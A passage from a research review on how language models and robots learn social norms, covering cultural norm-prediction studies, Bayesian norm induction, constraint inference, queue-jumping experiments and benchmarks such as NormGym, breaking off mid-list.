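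Norms can also settle what an instruction means. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, imagine a person in a shared kitchen who asks for "a mug" when one mug is clean and two contain old coffee. The clean mug is the right one if the person is about to drink something, but they probably want a dirty one if they are clearing up after an event. The assistant can work out which mug to pick up only from the task and the norms that go with it.

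Their test, SNIC, consists of 9,000 written scenes of this kind. The researchers first wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people to choose the object or objects the speaker might mean. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object favoured by the norm won or tied for the most votes, then generated variants by swapping objects and settings. The norms include using clean tools to cook, leaving decorative items alone and dealing with hazards first.

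Twelve models chose the right object about 44% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-4.1, scored 60%. When the prompt also listed the norms, the average rose to 71% and GPT-4.1 scored 99.6%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models know little about implicit norms of this sort but can follow them once somebody states them.

The human responses make that conclusion less secure. In the pooled published counts for the 51 scenes, only half of the responses picked the norm's object and nothing else, 34% picked it together with other objects, and 16% left it out, even though the researchers had kept these scenes because people favoured that object. SNIC has no human accuracy score, but 60% is not obviously worse than an ordinary person's score would be. The list of norms may have helped partly by revealing which of several defensible readings the researchers counted as correct. NormAct's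 results with scene descriptions also suggest that ignorance of norms is not the main problem for stronger models.

### Which country's norms?

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between societies. An earlier benchmark, NormAd, tested whether models could judge if behavior in etiquette situations from 75 countries was acceptable. Such judgments don't measure how strongly people object, though. People in two countries can both disapprove of a loud phone call but mind it to very different degrees.

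*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses the Global Study of Everyday Norms to measure such differences. In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations, including a library, a bus and a funeral. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings.

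All four models underestimated how much societies differ. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey, and correcting for sampling noise raised this only to 47% to 54%. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and surveyed ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

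GPT-5 was tested in both the American study and this one. Its average error was 9% of the scale's range for the United States and 17% across the 90 societies, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different scenarios.

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. These are GPT-5's correlations for some of them:

| Behaviour | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 |
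| Flirting | 0.58 |
| Laughing out loud | 0.28 |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 |
| Talking | 0.07 |

The models did best on behaviours that people tend to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in these behaviours. Travel guides presumably mention norms about kissing in public more often than norms about how loudly to talk on buses. But an assistant on a train mostly needs the norms at the bottom of the table, where the models did worst. It can know that talking is less welcome in a library than at a party, which is true nearly everywhere, but have almost no idea which countries are stricter about talking.

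Asking the models in the local language helped a little, raising the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 in a test on 16 societies, but they still understated the differences between societies. None reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. A designer who leaves out the location therefore gets something close to the model's predictions of American norms. Those predictions are not especially accurate. When the researchers ranked the surveyed societies by how well their survey results matched these default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

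The survey is an imperfect measure because it used convenience samples made up mostly of students, but this doesn't seem to explain the models' poor results. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with students' ratings, the average correlation was 0.30, against 0.28 for the general question.

Designers may be able to get better priors without surveying every norm in every society. The model in *Same flavours, different taste buds* predicts everyday norms from how much moral concern a behaviour raises, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive a society is to each kind. It accounts for 88% of the variance in 150 everyday norms across the 90 societies. Some of that variance presumably comes from differences between behaviours that hold everywhere, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the correlations above. If the approach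 works, a designer could estimate many local norms from a few facts about a society.

### What the data leave out

Some norms change from one train carriage to the next, so even a perfect table of national averages would be too coarse to capture them. NormBank's constraints can include the rules of a particular place. For example, one entry about smoking in a limousine depends on whether that limousine has a no-smoking rule. But someone has to know a local rule before they can add it to NormBank, and the agent has to find out which rule applies where it is.

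The collections also contain little data on how often people follow a norm. Appropriateness ratings measure approval, and most passengers might disapprove of phone calls in a carriage where many of them make calls anyway. An agent can therefore learn little from these ratings about people's empirical expectations. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports that the Global Study also collected answers about how common each behaviour is, but only about 377 per scenario, or roughly four per society. These answers record people's impressions, not counts of actual behaviour.

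These sources barely represent some groups. NormBank's annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022, and *Social Chemistry 101* covers English-speaking cultures in North America. The Global Study covered a much wider range of cultures, but its respondents were 27 years old on average, and more than half were students. An agent that relies on their ratings might misjudge what older train passengers will tolerate.

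Norms also change after researchers record them. The Global Study compared its results in 26 societies with a survey from about twenty years earlier. Everyday norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A written collection doesn't reflect such changes until somebody revises it. A language model's training text may mix several decades of opinion, so even a new model can give an agent an outdated prior.

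## Inferring a norm from what people do

Three people enter the café within a few minutes of each other. One is late for work, one is meeting a friend and one has a crying baby. All three could walk straight up to the counter, but each goes to the back of the line and waits. Any one of them might have a private reason to wait, such as wanting time to read the menu, but it is much less likely that all three do. A single rule against pushing in would explain why they all wait.

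When many people with different aims put up with the same inconvenience, a shared rule usually explains their behavior better than their separate wishes do. An agent can revise its prior about the local norms from this behavior, even if nobody states the rule or scolds someone for breaking it.

The inference depends on customers passing up an easier option. If a rail forced everyone to enter at the back, customers would go there with or without a norm, and the agent would learn nothing from watching them. The inference also depends on watching different people, because a customer who goes to the back on ten visits may just like standing there.

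### Do people reason this way?

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) proposed that people treat desires as belonging to individuals and norms as constraints on everyone in a situation. They tested this on 200 people in the United States with two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table although the restaurant has a tray-return station. In the other, a pedestrian drops crumpled paper in the street.

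Some participants estimated how likely the norm was beforehand, and how likely the character was to comply with and without it. Others estimated how likely the norm was after seeing what the character did. The researchers put the first set of estimates into Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and compared the results with the second set. The best model overall assumed that norms affect both what people want and what they do. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at an average of 0.939. As it predicted, people thought the norm less likely after somebody broke it.

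The study supports the general account better than the details. In the tray story, a model that included desires but not norms did as well as the best overall model (both 0.944), but clearly worse on littering (0.772 against 0.934). Each story had only one person who could follow the norm and one who could enforce it, so the study did not test whether people become surer of a norm as more strangers comply.

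### A model of norms as rules

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built artificial agents that infer norms from others' behaviour. At each step, agent $i$ observes the environment's state, $s$, and takes an action, $a_i$. The environment then moves to a new state, $s'$, and the agent receives a reward, $R_i(s, a_i, s')$, which represents what the agent itself wants.

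A norm, written ν, is a yes/no classifier of behaviour. It takes a history h, the record of states and actions so far, and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has violated the norm. Each norm takes one of two forms:

- A prohibition names some actions and a condition. An agent violates it by taking one of those actions when the result meets the condition. For example, moving onto a square is a violation if the square holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.
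- An obligation names a trigger, a result and a time limit. An agent violates it if the trigger occurs and the result does not follow in time. For example, once more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner has 20 steps to clean it.

In the café, "don't step up to the counter while someone who came earlier is waiting" would be a prohibition, and "if your phone rings, silence it within a few seconds" would be an obligation on the train.

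Agents care about norms because they subtract the expected cost of violations from their reward:

$$R'_i = R_i(s, a_i, s') - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu \mid h)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

Here $P_i(\nu \mid h)$ is the probability agent i gives to norm ν after history h, and $C_i(\nu)$ is the cost it attaches to breaking that norm. The sum runs over all candidate norms, but only those with ν(h) = 1 contribute. An agent that is 61% sure of a norm therefore counts 61% of the cost of breaking it. (How it should act on such a belief is a separate problem, covered in "Acting while unsure which norm holds".)

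To learn from others, the agent asks how likely their actions would be under each possible set of norms, N. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of N:

$$P_{t+1}(N) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h, s, N)\; P_t(N)}{P_t(a \mid h, s)}$$

$P_t(N)$ is the probability of N at step t, before the new observation, and a stands for the actions the other agents take in state s. The term $\pi(a \mid h, s, N)$ is the probability of those actions if N is in force. The denominator averages this probability over every possible set of norms, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

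The agent gets π by modelling the others as planners who know the norms and try to get what they want without breaking them. It first calculates the value of each action:

$$Q^N(s, a_j) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_j)\,\big[R^N(s, a_j, s') + \gamma V^N(s')\big]$$

$T(s' \mid s, a_j)$ is the probability that agent j's action leads to state s′. $R^N$ is the reward minus the penalty for breaking any prohibition in N, and $V^N(s')$ is the value of the best action available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When something triggers an obligation, the planner fulfills it before returning to its other goals.

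Better actions are more probable, but not certain:

$$\pi(a_j \mid h, s, N) \propto \exp\big(Q^N(s, a_j)\big)$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When a norm applies, a violation is unlikely but not impossible. An action that sacrifices reward is also unlikely unless some norm calls for it.

The assumption that everyone else knows the norms is often false, since other newcomers may be present. But it saves a lot of work, because the agent doesn't have to estimate what each person believes about the norms.

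The calculation is still too large to do exactly. With 68 candidate norms, there are 2⁶⁸ possible sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰. Oldenburg and Tan therefore update each norm separately, as if it were the only one:

$$\tilde{P}_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)\; \tilde{P}_t(\nu)$$

The tilde marks an approximate probability. This shortcut, known as a mean-field approximation, replaces the huge number of sets with 68 small calculations.

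In Bicchieri's terms, the model estimates an empirical expectation. The prior for a norm is the probability that all agents will comply with it at least a certain share of the time, and the model doesn't represent what people think others ought to do. It can distinguish a norm from a habit only if it has information about what people want. Without the information that people feel the cold, an agent could observe people wearing coats in winter and infer a norm of wearing them.

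### The coffee queue in numbers

The café robot can do a simple version of this calculation. All the numbers here are illustrative. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that a queue norm applies. If it does, a new arrival goes to the back with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, the arrival still goes to the back with probability 0.15, perhaps to read the menu. After the first person goes to the back, the probability of the norm is:

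$$P(\text{norm} \mid \text{back}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.19}{0.31} \approx 0.61$$

The robot then uses 0.61 as its prior for the next arrival, and so on.

| Observation | Probability with the norm | Probability without it | Belief in the norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.20 |
| First arrival goes to the back | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
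| Second arrival goes to the back | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Third arrival walks to the front | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The third arrival has such a large effect because walking to the front is 17 times as likely without the norm as with it, while going to the back is only about 6 times as likely with the norm as without it. The result is sensitive to how often people break the norm. If one person in ten pushed in even where a queue norm held, the same three arrivals would leave the robot's estimate at 0.51. The estimate would also rise again if people in the line objected, as described in "Learning from disapproval".

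The calculation treats the arrivals as independent, which they may not be. If the first two people are friends and the second simply follows the first, the second arrival adds no evidence and the robot's estimate should stay at 0.61.

The planning model could produce these probabilities. With only two options, front and back, the front would need to be worth about 1.7 more than the back to someone free to choose, and breaking the norm would need to carry a penalty of about 4.7. A robot would have to estimate both figures for strangers, and it can only guess how much of a hurry they are in.

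### Testing the model in a simulated orchard

Oldenburg and Tan tested their agents in a simulated world with apple trees, a river and marked territories. Agents gained 1 point per apple and lost 0.01 per action. Apples grew back more slowly when few were left nearby or the river was dirty. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", followed up to five norms, including limits on taking apples and duties to clean the river and pay the cleaner.

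A newcomer observed them for 300 steps while pursuing its own reward. It considered 68 candidate norms, including pointless ones such as "don't move while facing north". It gave each norm a prior probability of 0.05 and accepted a norm when its probability reached 0.95. The researchers ran each condition 13 times.

They measured recall, the share of the real norms that the newcomer accepted, and precision, the share of its accepted norms that were real. With all five norms in force, the averages were:

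| Steps observed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Recall never exceeded 0.83 in any condition, and precision never exceeded 0.47. The newcomer learned quickly compared with methods that learn by trial and error without planning, which can need millions of steps. But it also accepted more and more false norms over time. By the end it had accepted about four of the five real norms, along with about nine false ones. The averages imply that it accepted about nine to twelve false norms whether the experienced agents followed one norm or five.

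Some of the spurious norms came from states that the agents avoided by accident. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while more than 55% of the river was dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden in that state. The traveller's assistant could make the same mistake on a train with no phone signal, where nobody makes calls because nobody can. An assistant that knew there was no signal would expect silence whether or not there was a norm, so it would learn nothing from the silence.

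The newcomer also missed an obligation that was hard to fulfil. The farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner but often failed, because it had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do so. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the duty, and its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan conclude that a better learner should distinguish failure to comply with a norm from the absence of one. A café robot would need to make the same distinction if customers were supposed to return their cups to a rack that was usually full.

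Low precision also has a less harmful cause. The candidate list included the cleaner's duty at seven levels of dirt, from 30% to 60%. Anyone who cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty also does so whenever it is more than 40% dirty. Because the newcomer updated each norm separately, it could not recognise that one norm already explained the evidence for the others. The precision scores overstate the practical harm, because accepting a weaker version of a norm the newcomer already follows does not change its behaviour, whereas standing still whenever the river is dirty is a real problem.

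Oldenburg and Tan also replaced experienced agents with novices over several generations. A limit on taking apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The group forgot the obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a novice could learn its duties only from the one other agent in its role. In another experiment, three learners started with no norms but converged on shared ones, many of them pointless. One, "Don't move while facing east", apparently emerged in 6 of 13 runs. Robots that learn from each other in the same building could likewise settle on a norm that none of the people there hold.

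The newcomer had advantages that a café robot would lack. It could see every action, it had a good model of what the others wanted, and its list of possible norms included every real one. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply the prior over norms. That would help the robot with the list, but it would still have to work out what people want.

### Earlier routes to the same inference

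In Oren and Meneguzzi's *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), an agent infers norms by comparing what people do with what they could have done. It works out a person's goal and generates other plans that would reach it. Anything that appears in the alternatives but not in the person's actual plan may be forbidden, and anything that appears in every observed plan may be required. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never pass through London, even though that route would get them there, a norm may forbid it.

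The basic version assumes that nobody breaks norms, so a single queue-jumper would permanently rule out a duty to join at the back. An extended version counts the observations for and against each norm and accepts the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The three café arrivals give a ratio of two to one in favour of joining at the back, so this version would accept the norm with a threshold of 1.5. The Bayesian calculation gives the norm a probability of only 0.37 because it also accounts for how likely each action would be without the norm.

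The counting method ignores whether some options are slower or harder than others. Travellers may avoid London because the connection is slow, and Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that such differences can lead the method to infer false norms. There is also little evidence for the method. They mention an unpublished test on a simulated road network, in which it identified the norms when every driver complied but inferred many false obligations when it had only a few journeys to learn from.

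Ownership raises a related problem, because the agent may know the rule but not whom it protects. A bag on a café chair usually means that someone has taken the seat. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018), a Baxter robot learned norms and who owned what from spoken permissions and corrections rather than by watching people. When a user stopped it from throwing something away with "No Baxter, that's mine!", it treated the words as an ownership claim, a ban on throwing away that object and a more general norm. It then left the user's other red objects alone.

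The robot could also use a norm to infer ownership. If it knows that it must not throw away people's belongings, and someone stops it from binning a mug of unknown ownership, it can use Bayes' rule to raise its estimate of the probability that somebody owns the mug. In a simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and unfamiliar norms, the system made an average of 6.3 mistakes when told to throw away everything it was allowed to. A system that assumed everything was allowed would have made 15. The gain was much smaller when the task was to collect blocks, with 6.3 mistakes compared with 8.75.

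Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is closer to the café inference. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse constrained version starts with the behaviour and usually a known reward, then looks for the restrictions that explain why people didn't earn more. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry developed an influential version in 2019. In simplified form, the probability of a path ξ that avoids every forbidden state is:

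$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

C is the set of forbidden states, R(ξ) is the total reward along the path ξ, and Z(C) is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all paths that avoid C. A path that enters a forbidden state has probability zero.

Suppose nobody walks through the space directly in front of the counter, although that is the fastest way to get coffee. Adding this space to C removes many attractive paths from Z(C), which makes the paths people actually took more probable. The more attractive the unused paths, the stronger the evidence that something forbids them. But this formula suits physical barriers better than social norms, because it gives any path that violates a constraint probability zero, so a single queue-jumper would rule out a constraint that everyone else respects.

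### More recent methods for inferring constraints

Early methods also assumed that everyone they observed had the same aims. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, dropped this assumption. Their algorithm sorts paths into groups with different preferences and searches for restrictions that make every group's behaviour more likely. In their simulation, some walkers preferred grass and others preferred rocks, but neither group could enter water. From ten unlabelled paths of each kind, the algorithm identified the water as forbidden. On a 5 × 5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods.

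This looks like direct support for the idea that different aims make a shared rule easier to see, though modelling those aims separately seems to have contributed little to the improvement. When Shah and colleagues made the algorithm assume that all the walkers had the same preferences, its average error was 0.0267, against 0.0233 when it allowed for two types, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The algorithm also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had happened to walk there, much as the newcomer in the orchard misread the dirty river. A designer also has to specify the number of types in advance, which would be hard in a café.

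A learned constraint may also depend on the bodies of the people who demonstrated it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved under idealised conditions that these methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failure itself. A careful driver never gets to where hitting a tree is inevitable, so the method marks an area around the tree as off-limits too. The size of that area depends on how well the car steers and brakes. In the office corridor, a robot that learned from how close people get before they swerve could pick up a margin that suits human bodies but is too small for a robot that takes longer to stop.

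Many methods learn a rule partly by breaking it while exploring, or from records of behaviour that may break it. Both are undesirable for a robot among strangers. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid both in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their method learns how the environment responds to actions and uses this to generate small changes to each expert demonstration that would have earned more reward. It treats these changes as evidence of a constraint because the experts didn't make them. In simulated robot-control tasks, it learned constraints more safely and from less data than existing methods that work from fixed records.

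That reasoning requires experts who rarely miss an easy improvement. Café customers miss such improvements more often, and one who failed to notice a second, shorter line would look as though they were obeying a rule against joining it.

### Do language models learn by watching?

Language models have broad prior knowledge of norms, but current ones seem poor at revising their beliefs when they see others comply. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated community with a hidden norm and tracked their stated beliefs. Those beliefs hardly became more accurate after the agents saw others comply.

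In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within distance 6 of members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. Even if the norm would make each move only 10% less likely, the 173 moves, treated as independent evidence, would reduce the odds of the norm by a factor of about 80 million.

Other newcomers copy too much. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), language models try to join a group that shares its reasoning about exam questions only with those who follow a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Newcomers that only remembered past discussions rarely followed the norm, and a separate component for inferring norms helped considerably. But when the group also had habits that nobody enforced, newcomers copied those too. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but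 the newcomer described it as also requiring another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

Better Bayesian reasoning about behaviour would not always let an agent tell a norm from a shared habit. If everyone in a group writes "velmish", their separate preferences are a poor explanation, but the group may still not care whether anyone uses the word. When a habit is inconvenient, its persistence suggests a norm, because people would probably drop it if nobody expected it of them. A habit that takes no extra effort can look exactly like a norm until somebody breaks it and the others either react or carry on.

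## Learning from disapproval

On a quiet train, everyone is silent and nearly everyone is reading. A traveller's assistant cannot tell from this alone whether passengers are expected to be silent, to read, or both. Then a man closes his book and looks out of the window, and nobody objects. When a woman answers her phone, two people look up and a third sighs. Both passengers stopped doing what the others were doing, but only the phone call drew disapproval, so the assistant can infer that silence is expected and reading is optional.

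To learn from such reactions, an agent needs what Gillian Hadfield and colleagues call normative competence. As Li and colleagues summarise the definition, a competent agent detects sanctions, traces them to their cause, and adjusts both its own conduct and its responses to other people's violations.

An agent may not recognise a sigh as a sanction, or it may mistake a sigh over a crossword for one. Working out which behaviour caused the disapproval is often harder. If the assistant rings the hotel on speakerphone and a passenger glares, the passenger may object to the call, the volume or the receptionist's voice. A spoken complaint would settle it, but Wynn and colleagues point out that people often sanction one another with silence, avoidance or exclusion, which carry little information about the rule. The assistant can still narrow down the cause by comparing similar cases. If another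 passenger makes a quiet call through earphones and nobody looks up, the passengers probably mind the noise rather than the call.

Enforcement belongs in the definition because a norm lasts only if group members respond to violations. None of the experiments below tests whether an agent enforces norms, and it is far from clear that café customers would accept a reprimand from a robot.

### What one rebuke is worth

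The café robot's estimate that a queue norm applies stood at 0.37 after the third arrival walked to the front. It can now use the reaction of the people in line. Suppose somebody objects with probability 0.5 if the norm is in force. If there is no norm, somebody still objects with probability 0.02, since people occasionally snap at strangers. After an objection, the estimate becomes:

$$P(\text{norm} \mid \text{rebuke}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.37}{0.5 \times 0.37 + 0.02 \times 0.63} \approx 0.94$$

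If nobody objects, it becomes:

$$P(\text{norm} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.37}{0.5 \times 0.37 + 0.98 \times 0.63} \approx 0.23$$

The rebuke multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 25, while silence roughly halves them, so about five silences would cancel one rebuke. This counts only the reactions, and each new queue-jumper is also evidence against the norm. After the rebuke, the robot is slightly surer of the norm than it was before the queue-jumper arrived, when its estimate was 0.91.

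The rebuke is strong evidence mainly because the chance of being told off where there is no queue norm was set at 0.02, which is a guess. If people in such places told off one in ten of those who walked straight to the counter, the same rebuke would raise the estimate only to 0.75. An agent that overlooks how irritable people can be will infer norms that don't exist.

### How often people object to queue-jumpers

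The other assumed figure, 0.5, is about right for one person pushing into an ordinary queue, judging by Milgram's New York experiment, whose full results appeared in 1986. But when Milgram's team varied the situation, the share of queues in which anyone objected ranged from 5% to 91%.

In some queues, two intruders pushed in together. In others, one or two assistants had joined the queue beforehand, and the intruder stepped in front of them. These assistants, known as buffers, kept quiet, so the nearest real customer was further back. Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues (2014), in *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?*, reproduce the share of queues in which the person in each place objected:

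| | Directly ahead of the intruder | First place behind | Second place behind | Third place behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intruder | 22.7% | 36.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| One intruder, one buffer | 12.5% | buffer | 16.7% | 0% |
| One intruder, two buffers | 5% | buffer | buffer | 0% |
| Two intruders | 21.7% | 86.9% | 43.5% | 9.1% |
| Two intruders, one buffer | 10% | buffer | 20% | 0% |
| Two intruders, two buffers | 10% | buffer | buffer | 15% |

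The 129 queues are spread over six conditions, so each row covers only about 20 and only large differences are informative. The person directly ahead of the intruder loses no time, yet objected in more than a fifth of the queues without buffers, so this person was enforcing a rule rather than protecting a place. The second person behind loses exactly as much time as the first but objected less than half as often, so objecting seems to be mainly the job of whoever stands right behind the gap.

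When the person directly behind an intruder does nothing, the next person in line is not much more likely to object. The second person behind a lone intruder objected in 14.3% of queues when the first was a real customer, and in 16.7% when the first was a buffer, someone planted there to stay silent. A robot waiting in line that stays quiet when someone pushes in directly ahead of it acts as a buffer, and may suppress the reaction it needs to learn from.

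The robot's conclusions should depend on these circumstances. Starting from 0.37 each time, and keeping the probability of an objection without a norm at 0.02, the estimates are:

| | Chance of an objection under the norm | Estimate after an objection | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two intruders | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| One intruder | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| One intruder, one buffer | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
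| One intruder, two buffers | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

(The 0.25 is approximate; the figures by place imply that somebody objected in between 17% and 29% of those queues.) Silence is strong evidence that no norm applies when two people push in together, but almost no evidence when the nearest real customer is three places back.

Silence also doesn't mean approval. *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* lists Milgram's explanations for why people say nothing when someone pushes in. People standing one behind another and facing the same way find it hard to act as a group, anyone who confronts an intruder risks losing their own place, and fighting over every intrusion would delay everybody. U2 fans queueing overnight were upset even when someone pushed in behind them, and Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, conclude that norms of procedural justice (first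 come, first served) govern such queues. More people probably disapprove of pushing in than say so.

Even when people object, a robot may miss it. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, people took physical action in 10% of Milgram's queues, from a tap on the shoulder to pushing the intruder out. They objected aloud in 21% and with looks or gestures in 15%. A robot that understands speech well but can't read faces would miss many of the looks and gestures. It could also misread some of the spoken objections, which ranged from "No way! The line's back there" to "Um … are you waiting to buy a ticket?" A robot might take the second as a real question, answer it, and stay where it was.

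A well-behaved newcomer may also have less chance to learn from disapproval because of where they are standing. In a 1967 survey of ticket queues at a Melbourne stadium, which Krawczyk and colleagues include, 46% of people in roughly the first hundred places had seen a hostile response to someone pushing in, compared with 27% of those beyond about the two-hundredth place.

### NormGym and the use of arbitrary norms

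A language model that joins the back of a queue may have learned to do so from the people in front of it or from reading about queues. Researchers can tell these apart by using arbitrary norms, which are rules that a group enforces even though what they require serves no evident purpose. For example, a newcomer could not learn from general reading that customers in a particular café must leave by the left-hand door.

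Arbitrary norms are common outside the laboratory too, such as rules about hats, greetings and which words are rude. People enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm, so a newcomer that followed only the rules it could see a reason for would often offend people. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) argues that arbitrary norms can even be useful, because they give a group more practice at spotting and punishing violations.

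In NormGym, Li and colleagues placed a newcomer among five to nine scripted agents in a grid world. The ten layouts represent places such as a café, a bank and a library. There are 50 hidden norms in four families:

- Access norms restrict where an agent may go, for example by forbidding one exit.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when it moves, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue at a counter, such as a zigzag or a line that bends left.
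- Allocation norms divide up seats, doors or space, for example by shirt colour.

The newcomer has an ordinary task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It can break the norm at any time, but when it does, a red cross appears on it for one step and it loses 20 points, twice what it gains for completing either half of the task. Other agents also get a red cross when they break the norm, and at least one background agent does so during the learning period. The instructions mention that a social norm may apply, so the newcomer doesn't have to suspect this on its own.

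Learning lasts 200 steps, during which the newcomer keeps a written hypothesis about the norm. The researchers then freeze the hypothesis and test it in new situations where the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means completing the whole task without a violation. These are the results in the layout where the newcomer had learned:

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
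|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% |

Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 3.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was learning the norm. Most of what the models learned carried over to unfamiliar layouts, where Claude Opus 5 still scored 51.3%.

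The human score of 88% shows that people can solve the tasks, not how well a typical person does. The researchers tested people on 25 of the norms. Fifty people attempted two each, so about four people tried each norm, and only the best result counted. The models had a single learning run per norm. An average person would presumably score below 88%, but the published results don't include that figure.

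A drawback of using arbitrary norms is that the agent can't combine disapproval with prior knowledge, as it could in a real setting. In a real café, the robot already suspects that there is a queue, and a rebuke mainly helps it choose between a few plausible rules. NormGym tests the harder task of finding a rule that the agent had little reason to expect, so a model that scores 55% there could do considerably better in an ordinary café.

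### Learning mainly from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues found that the models' hypotheses improved most when the newcomer itself broke the norm, less when it saw another agent punished, and hardly at all when it saw others comply. The stronger models learned quickly for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

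Learning only from its own mistakes is a serious weakness in a robot that moves among strangers. It has to annoy somebody in every new place before it learns anything there, and Milgram's results suggest that the first few people it annoys may not tell it.

Part of the gap may be due to how the researchers presented the evidence. The prompt mentioned each of the newcomer's penalties in words, and the newcomer's written memory kept up to five of these episodes after they had dropped out of the last ten steps. A penalty for another agent appeared only as a red cross in that step's picture. The written record of earlier steps gave the other agents' positions but not their penalties. The models therefore had to notice the cross, work out which move had caused it, and mention it in their reasoning to remember it later. A fairer comparison would record everyone's penalties the same way.

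The format explains less of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to learn from unpunished moves. Every violation in NormGym gets a red cross, so a single move without one is enough to refute a rule forbidding that move. The instructions didn't say that every violation gets a cross, and the model could remember only the last ten steps, but it could have dropped its false rule about other groups at any of the 173 moves that contradicted it.

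The final hypotheses also contained many false or redundant rules. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol split each hypothesis into separate rules and classify them. For Claude Opus 5, the highest scorer, 43% of the rules were spurious and another 29% restated the task. In one case, it correctly inferred that the queue bent left, but it also added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Extra rules lower the joint score only if they stop the agent from finishing, so a model can score well even when many of the rules it infers about what people mind are false.

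### Copying habits along with the norm

*Reading the Room* shows the same tendency in conversation, where Wynn and colleagues could measure it directly. The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, discusses 50 exam questions with two GPT-5 Nano agents, which reply "No response" to any message that breaks the group's hidden norm. The 48 norms in the study include adding a tick symbol, starting with a greeting and using the word "true" exactly twice. The newcomer mostly watches at first and mostly takes part later.

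A memory of past discussions was not enough to learn the norm, even for a much stronger Claude Sonnet model. The researchers tried four designs for the separate component, which rewrites the newcomer's messages before sending them:

- Direct Edit makes the message resemble earlier transcripts, without stating any rule.
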